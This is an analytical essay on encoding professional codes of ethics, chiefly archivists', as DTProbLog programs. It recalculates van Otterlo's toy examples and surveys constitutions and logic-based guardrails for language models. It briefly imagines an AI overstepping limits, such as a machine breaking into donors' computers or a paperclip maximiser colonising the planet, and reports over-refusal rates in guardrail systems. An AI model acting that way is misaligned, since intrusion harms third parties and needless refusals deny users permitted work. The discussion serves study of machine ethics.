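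Someone would have to make such decisions for almost every important word. The 1955 code refers to "proper restrictions" and "the public interest", and under the 2012 version, archivists should "minimize restrictions and maximize ease of access". Following the second phrase literally would mean opening every file, although it looks easy to program and, as Van Otterlo notes, sounds like something a utilitarian would maximise. He lists translating vague language into logic among the unsolved problems and hopes research on AI and law will help.

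The writers of a code may not want anyone to execute it. Ferguson and colleagues report that IFLA's director of policy described its 2012 code as a document "intended to promote professional reflection". Professionals also sometimes refuse to follow rules. Van Otterlo retells a case from their study in which a government told librarians not to buy books from a particular country, and the librarians had to choose between the law and their convictions. He suggests building laws into the machine as well, but a machine that always obeyed them would have stopped buying the books.

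Other critics doubt that machines should make ethical judgments at all. In their 2019 article *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, as unconvincing. They argued that commercial development should stop until someone offers better reasons. In VU Amsterdam's *How to make AI more ethical*, Emma Beauxis-Aussalet warns that anyone who lets an AI make an ethical judgment must have considered every aspect of the situation, but can never be sure they have. Neither criticism is a reply to van Otterlo, but Beauxis-Aussalet's applies to any code he might choose. It also applies to human archivists, although they can notice something new in a case and ask a colleague.

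### Paperclips and the off-switch

Van Otterlo took much of his account of value learning from researchers who worried about far more powerful machines, including Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also took one of their standard examples seriously. In Murray Shanahan's version, a small company asks a superintelligent AI to maximise its paperclip production, and the AI colonises the planet to get materials. Van Otterlo concluded that a reward function isn't enough, because a machine can pursue a human goal in ways no human would consider.

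A code of ethics helps by adding other things that matter, but it was written for people, so it had no need to forbid what no archivist would do. A powerful machine with the goal of promoting access might break into donors' computers to obtain more records. In 1955, when the code was written, hardly anyone would have thought to rule this out. The code's phrases about the public interest and proper restrictions do cover the case, but only for a machine that understands them as people do.

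Van Otterlo thought it "naive" to hope for a big red button that would shut down rogue systems, and preferred to design ethics into them. His survey quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who pointed out that people can turn a machine off in time only if they know that the danger point has come. This is a good reason not to rely on the button alone, but someone may still need to switch off a machine whose makers have misunderstood the professional code.

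He compared superintelligence to nuclear technology and thought it might set off a similar arms race. Still, he wanted researchers to deal first with the ethical problems of existing algorithms. In 2018 he cited a panel of experts, half of whom expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Most expected superintelligence about 30 years after that. On that schedule there was time to begin with archives. Many researchers now expect both much sooner, which makes his order of priorities harder to defend.

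### Constitutions for language models

The closest thing to van Otterlo's proposal in today's AI comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish values in ordinary prose and use them to train their language models. Anthropic has used a written constitution to train its Claude models since 2022. In the original method, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, and the company then trained it on the revisions. OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024.

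This avoids much of the translation problem. A language model has read countless uses of phrases like "the public interest", so nobody has to define them in logic. It also weakens van Otterlo's first claim, because he compared written codes mainly with learning from observed behaviour, and text in which people argue about values is a much richer source. But he wanted a machine whose values people could read in the program itself. People can read the constitution, but not its effects on the model, which are spread over billions of numerical weights. Claude citing a principle to justify an answer doesn't prove that the principle produced it. Unlike a professional code, the constitution is written by a company that can change it alone, which is the kind of self-regulation he distrusted.

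*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence on whether training of this sort works, from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

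In the last result, the model got better at the cases it had practised without becoming more reliable elsewhere, which supports van Otterlo's suspicion of learning from examples alone. The benefit from documents about the constitution also fits his idea that written values are a useful place to start. But advice on dilemmas and stories about good behaviour are examples too, so the experiments don't show that a written code is necessary. They also tested a company's constitution rather than a profession's code, and none of the models executed explicit rules of the kind he had in mind.

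The experiments also cannot settle whether a logic program would do better than a trained model. A logic program would apply its rules every time, but it can fail when a case falls outside its definitions. A more direct test of starting from a professional code would be to train the same model with and without an archivists' code and compare the two versions' decisions on dilemmas like those Ferguson and colleagues collected.

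## Ethics written as a program: the examples recalculated

Van Otterlo included four small programs in his conference paper to show that a machine could compute with written values. He called them declarative decision-theoretic ethical programs (DDTEPs). Their readable facts and rules give the available choices, the probabilities of their effects and the value of each outcome. Three solve toy dilemmas, and the fourth determines which researcher may publish a document from an archive. All four are short enough to check by hand, and the archive program does not work quite as he intended.

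### How a program reaches a decision

The programs are in DTProbLog, the language van Otterlo had helped to design. The earlier example of an archive that must decide whether to release a file takes four lines:

```
?::release.
0.2::exposure :- release.
utility(release, 10).
utility(exposure, -30).
```

The question mark indicates a choice the program has to make. The symbol `:-` means "if", so the second line gives a probability of 0.2 that the file exposes someone's secrets if the archive releases it. A rule without a number in front always holds. The last two lines assign values to events.

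*DTProbLog* (Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues, 2010) calls a particular set of choices a strategy and defines its utility as its expected reward, which works like the expected utility of a single action. Releasing the file scores 10 × 1 − 30 × 0.2 = 4 and refusing scores 0, so the program releases it.

The solver looks for the decisions with the highest expected reward, according to *Umbrella*, KU Leuven's tutorial on the language. This search can be long because *n* yes-or-no choices allow 2^*n* strategies (*Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, 2024). Eight choices give 256 strategies, and 30 give more than a billion. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore developed exact and approximate solvers that use compact diagrams instead of a plain list.

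### A car and a cake

In the first example, a car can hit a wall, which kills its passenger, or drive on into three pedestrians, a baby and a trash can. Shortened and with some names changed, the main rules are:

```
?::hit_wall; ?::drive_on.
killed(X) :- drive_on, in_front_of_car(X).
utility(hit_wall, -30).
utility(killed(X), -10) :- pedestrian(X).
utility(killed(X), -20) :- baby(X).
```

Hitting the wall scores −30 for the passenger's death. Driving on scores 3 × (−10) − 20 = −50, with the trash can counted as zero, so the car hits the wall. If the passenger's death counted −60, the car would drive into the pedestrians and the baby under the same program.

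The program includes no justification for counting one passenger as much as three pedestrians. A manufacturer might well prefer the −60. Van Otterlo cites a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred a car that would protect them. Buyers could at least read the number. They might also notice that the car cannot choose to brake, because the program chooses only among the actions its author listed.

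The second example, "cake or death", is deliberately absurd. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake or to kill three people, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Without asking, the expected value of baking is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and that of killing is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent chooses to ask first because it can then do whichever is ethical, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0.

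Van Otterlo then raised the number of people to seven, each worth 1 point, and added probabilities that particular people would like the cake. Killing was now worth 3.5 points and baking 2.455. When he also deducted 20 points for asking, the program killed the seven people without asking. A deduction of 2.5 would have been enough, because asking adds only the 2.455 points from baking when baking is right.

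The program's values are explicit, but they don't forbid anything. Killing people when killing is wrong scores 0, the same as doing nothing. With a penalty of 1 for each wrongful death, killing would be worth 0 on average and the agent would bake. If the reward for each ethical killing then rose from 1 to 2, killing would again be worth 3.5 and the agent would go back to it. Only a hard constraint, such as a rule against killing without asking, would hold whatever the rewards were.

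The third example works in much the same way. A robot is fetching an object from a room that may be on fire. It scores 7.675 if it first asks whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Without asking, it scores 5.6 for taking the long route and 5.625 for the short one.

### Who gets the important document

The archive program comes closest to van Otterlo's real interest. Four researchers want to publish from an archive that holds two documents, one about Area 51 and a dull one about stamps. If publication has an impact, the Area 51 document is worth 100 points and the stamp document 1. The program estimates each researcher's chance of making an impact. A high h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, gives a researcher authority with probability 0.9, and a low one with probability 0.2. A large social network gives reach with probability 0.9, and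 a small one with probability 0.1. Either authority or reach is enough for an impact.

The researcher called carol has a low h-index and a large network. The chance that carol has neither authority nor reach is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which leaves a 0.92 chance of impact. The same calculation for everyone gives the fourth column of this table:

| Researcher | h-index | Network | Chance of impact | Chance after training |
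|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann | high | small | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| bob | low | small | 0.28 | 0.999999994 |
| carol | low | large | 0.92 | 0.999999993 |
| dan | high | not given | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Each document can go to only one person, and nobody can have both. The best strategy gives carol the Area 51 document and ann the stamps, for a total of 100 × 0.92 + 1 × 0.91 = 92.91, the figure van Otterlo reports. The margin is so thin that if a large network gave reach with probability 0.88 instead of 0.9, carol's chance would fall to 0.904 and ann would get the Area 51 document.

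There was supposed to be a third route to impact, through help from connected colleagues. In the program, ann has a connection to bob on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and bob has one to carol on Google Scholar. The rule for using these connections is:

```
impact(P,T) :- topic(T), help(P,T), impact(A,T).
```

Here P and A are people and T is a topic. The rule should require that P has help from A, written `help(P,A)`, but it requires that P has help from a topic. Since only people can be connected, the condition is never true. A second error is that the facts use the name `researchgate_connection`, while the rule that reads them uses `researchgate`. The Google Scholar facts have the same problem.

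The reported total of 92.91 is exactly what the program gives when nobody helps anybody, so these mistakes aren't just misprints. Correcting both raises carol's chance to about 0.944 and ann's to about 0.938, for a total of about 95.37. The documents still go to the same two people, which may be why nobody noticed the mistakes.

### What the program learned

Van Otterlo acknowledged that the probabilities might look arbitrary, so he had the program learn them from a few cases in which a researcher had or had not made an impact. With the learned probabilities, the best total was 101, with the Area 51 document going to dan and the stamps to ann. He thought this made sense because both have high h-indices.

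The learned numbers don't support that explanation. A high h-index now gives authority with probability 1.0, and a low one with probability 0.99999999. For the Area 51 document, dan leads carol by less than a millionth of a point. There is no difference between dan and ann, so the solver could equally have swapped their documents. A small network now gives more reach than a large one (0.39 against 0.30), although this hardly matters when everyone is almost certain to have authority.

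The numbers also conflict with the cases they came from. The only cases involving bob and carol are failures, and ann failed once in five, yet the trained program gives all three a near-certain chance of success. All the failures concern the same topic, t5. Perhaps t5 was missing from the program's list of topics, in which case nobody could have made an impact with it and the failures would not have affected the training. Van Otterlo warned in a footnote that there were very few data and that the exact numbers were only illustrative. The example shows that training can change the verdict, but not that it improves it.

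An outsider can find all of these faults with the printed rules and a calculator, which is good evidence for van Otterlo's claim that such programs are easier to inspect. If a neural network had contained a route to impact that never worked, there would have been no faulty line to point to. But the faults were still published, even though the program is only a few dozen lines long and was written by an expert in the language. A real archive might need thousands of rules, which someone would have to be paid to read.

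### Impact instead of access

A bigger problem is that the program encodes no clause of the archivists' code. It rewards impact and gives no weight to access or to putting researchers in touch with each other. Van Otterlo presented ranking by scholarly quality as only one possible solution, in a proof of concept, but it is his main illustration of how a code of ethics could become a program.

Van Otterlo introduces the example with a dilemma from the archivist Elena Danielson, who wrote in 1989 about "equal intellectual access". Two people may both have permission to use an archive, but the one who can spend weeks searching will find more. Archivists can add to the inequality by helping some researchers more than others, perhaps because they think more highly of those researchers' work. The program resolves this dilemma by basing access on a judgment of the researcher's quality, and such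 judgments are one of the causes of the inequality Danielson described.

It also resembles the behaviour of Paul, van Otterlo's fictional robot archivist, who puts a researcher's rival first on nearly the same two criteria. Paul goes further and predicts, partly from the researcher's diary and a forecast of damp weather, that the researcher won't work hard enough anyway. Archive robots in the story are themselves ranked, so Paul also benefits from impact. The program seems no fairer to bob than Paul is to the researcher.

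Part of the unfairness comes from the constraint that each document goes to one person. Without the two constraints, the original program would give both documents to all four researchers and score 304.01. This would be closer to the archivists' code, although van Otterlo was deciding who could publish a document first, which only one person can do.

The program could also make bob's position worse over time. If bob never gets an important document, bob never makes an impact, and later training data will seem to confirm that the archive was right. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses ProbLog, the language that DTProbLog extends, to write assumptions about such biases as readable rules. In its example, one in ten creditworthy applicants from a poor neighbourhood is refused a loan because of bias, so mary, who lives there, has a 0.9 chance of getting one, while john, who doesn't, has a 1.0 chance.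 An archive could similarly add a rule that researchers with small networks used to get less help, so that the program wouldn't treat their low impact as a sign of low ability.

### One scale for every value

All four programs add up values on a single scale. Van Otterlo noted that the car program therefore has to compare the values of different victims directly, and he left open whether professions need more than one measure. Comparing values this way is harder in an archive, where privacy, access and a donor's trust are different kinds of value.

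*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that numerical rewards tend to suit consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. It proposes giving a learning system default rules that hold unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. An archive could have the default "open files on request" and give priority to "keep a living person's secrets". A file containing such secrets would then stay closed however famous the applicant was. But unless someone had written another exception, it would also stay closed if the secret were trivial and the research could save lives, differences of degree that numerical rewards handle better.

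Another approach is to test the reasons behind a rule before a machine uses it. A contribution to the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) does this with logical formulas instead of utilities. One formula expresses the generalisation principle, which roughly requires that the reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Paul might fail this test, because if every archive robot withheld boxes from weaker scholars to rise in the rankings, none would rise.

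A program can list several duties and still measure them all on a single scale. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recall the philosopher W. D. Ross's objection that any ethical theory with only one principle will fail, because people have several duties that can conflict. Michael and Susan Anderson used Ross's idea in their programs. Two of these, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for reminding elderly patients to take their medicine, still multiply each duty by a weight and choose the action with the highest sum.

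Van Otterlo relied on openness to protect individuals in his utilitarian programs, but in the archive program this means only that bob can read why he gets nothing. Guaranteeing at least one document to whoever has waited longest would protect individuals more. If that person were bob, the best strategy would give carol the Area 51 document and bob the stamps, for a total of 92.28, which is 0.63 points lower than without the guarantee. The program would otherwise still maximise impact.

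### Proofs about programs

Because everything in a DDTEP is logic, van Otterlo hoped that people could prove how it would behave. He suggested a guarantee that the car program reaches a value of at least 10 in any traffic decision. His program can't meet this guarantee because none of its utilities is above zero. Its best choice in the example scores −30.

Other guarantees would be more useful. The archive program has eight yes-or-no choices, which give 256 possible strategies. The constraints leave 21 of them, few enough for a person to confirm that no document ever goes to two people. Checking whether a new connection between researchers can change anyone's chance of impact would have exposed the broken help rule. Van Otterlo also expected to be able to prove that a machine complied with its code of ethics, but this is possible only if the program contains that code's clauses.

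### Rules from cases and from language models

In the archive example, training adjusts the probabilities but not the rules. Dyoub and colleagues proposed a system that learns the rules. They don't cite van Otterlo, but they also start from codes of ethics, in their case for customer service chatbots, and find that principles such as honesty are too abstract to apply directly. A trainer therefore describes particular cases and judges whether the chatbot behaved ethically, and the system looks for a general rule that fits those judgments. If the trainer objects to several replies that recommend a product without mentioning a known fault, the system could learn that such replies are unethical and add that rule to its program.

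The method, inductive logic programming, can work with few examples, and people can read the rules it learns. The researchers wanted ethicists or other competent judges to approve these rules. The paper doesn't measure how often the rules are right, and they can only be as good as the trainer's judgments.

Language models have since made it easier to write rules. In Zhong, Song and Pagnucco's (2025) *Principles2Plan*, a user describes a situation and names principles such as privacy, and a language model drafts specific rules with a justification for each. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5. A conventional planning program then treats the ratings as costs and displays its plan beside one made without the rules. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the model successfully generated code 82.2% of the time. Drafting rules this way helps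 with the translation problem that van Otterlo left unsolved, but the ratings again place ethical features on a single scale.

In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use the language model to estimate the probability of certain facts about each request and draft answer, such as that the request is harmful or that the answer is a refusal. Rules in ProbLog then determine whether to keep the answer, refuse or rewrite it, or help more. If any rule about unsafe answers reaches a probability above 0.5, the system disregards the rules about excessive refusal. This gives safety a kind of priority that van Otterlo's sums lack.

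They tested the system on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, with another language model grading the answers. The system reduced unsafe answers from 22.0% to 0.5%, while a language model judging the answers without the logic reduced them to 6.0%. But the system wrongly refused 14.4% of the safe prompts, against 5.2% for the model judge. Rules that used 16 kinds of fact worked better than rules that used four, but using 24 brought no further improvement. An inspector can see which rule led to a refusal and what probability the model assigned to each fact, but not why it assigned that probability.

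Rules written by language models also contain mistakes like the one in the archive program. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn the written policies of two simulated customer services into rules. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One rule required customers to identify themselves before any action, which blocked the tools that identify them. Other rules checked for information that the tool in question doesn't take, much as the help rule checked for a person where it had a topic.

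The checks needed no language model, and a similar check could have caught van Otterlo's slip. They can't catch a rule that runs properly but does the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues found one such rule only by replaying recorded conversations. It would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

The equivalent test for a program meant to follow a professional code is to try it on cases drawn from each clause. *TenetBench* (2026) does this for language models. It covers 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode, most of which treated a request to breach a professional code as ordinary work. The models conformed best to clauses that protect confidential information and worst to those on conflicts of interest and procedure. For the archive program, one case would be two scholars who are studying the same papers and would be happy to meet. The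 program could give the papers to one of them, but it has no action for introducing them to each other.
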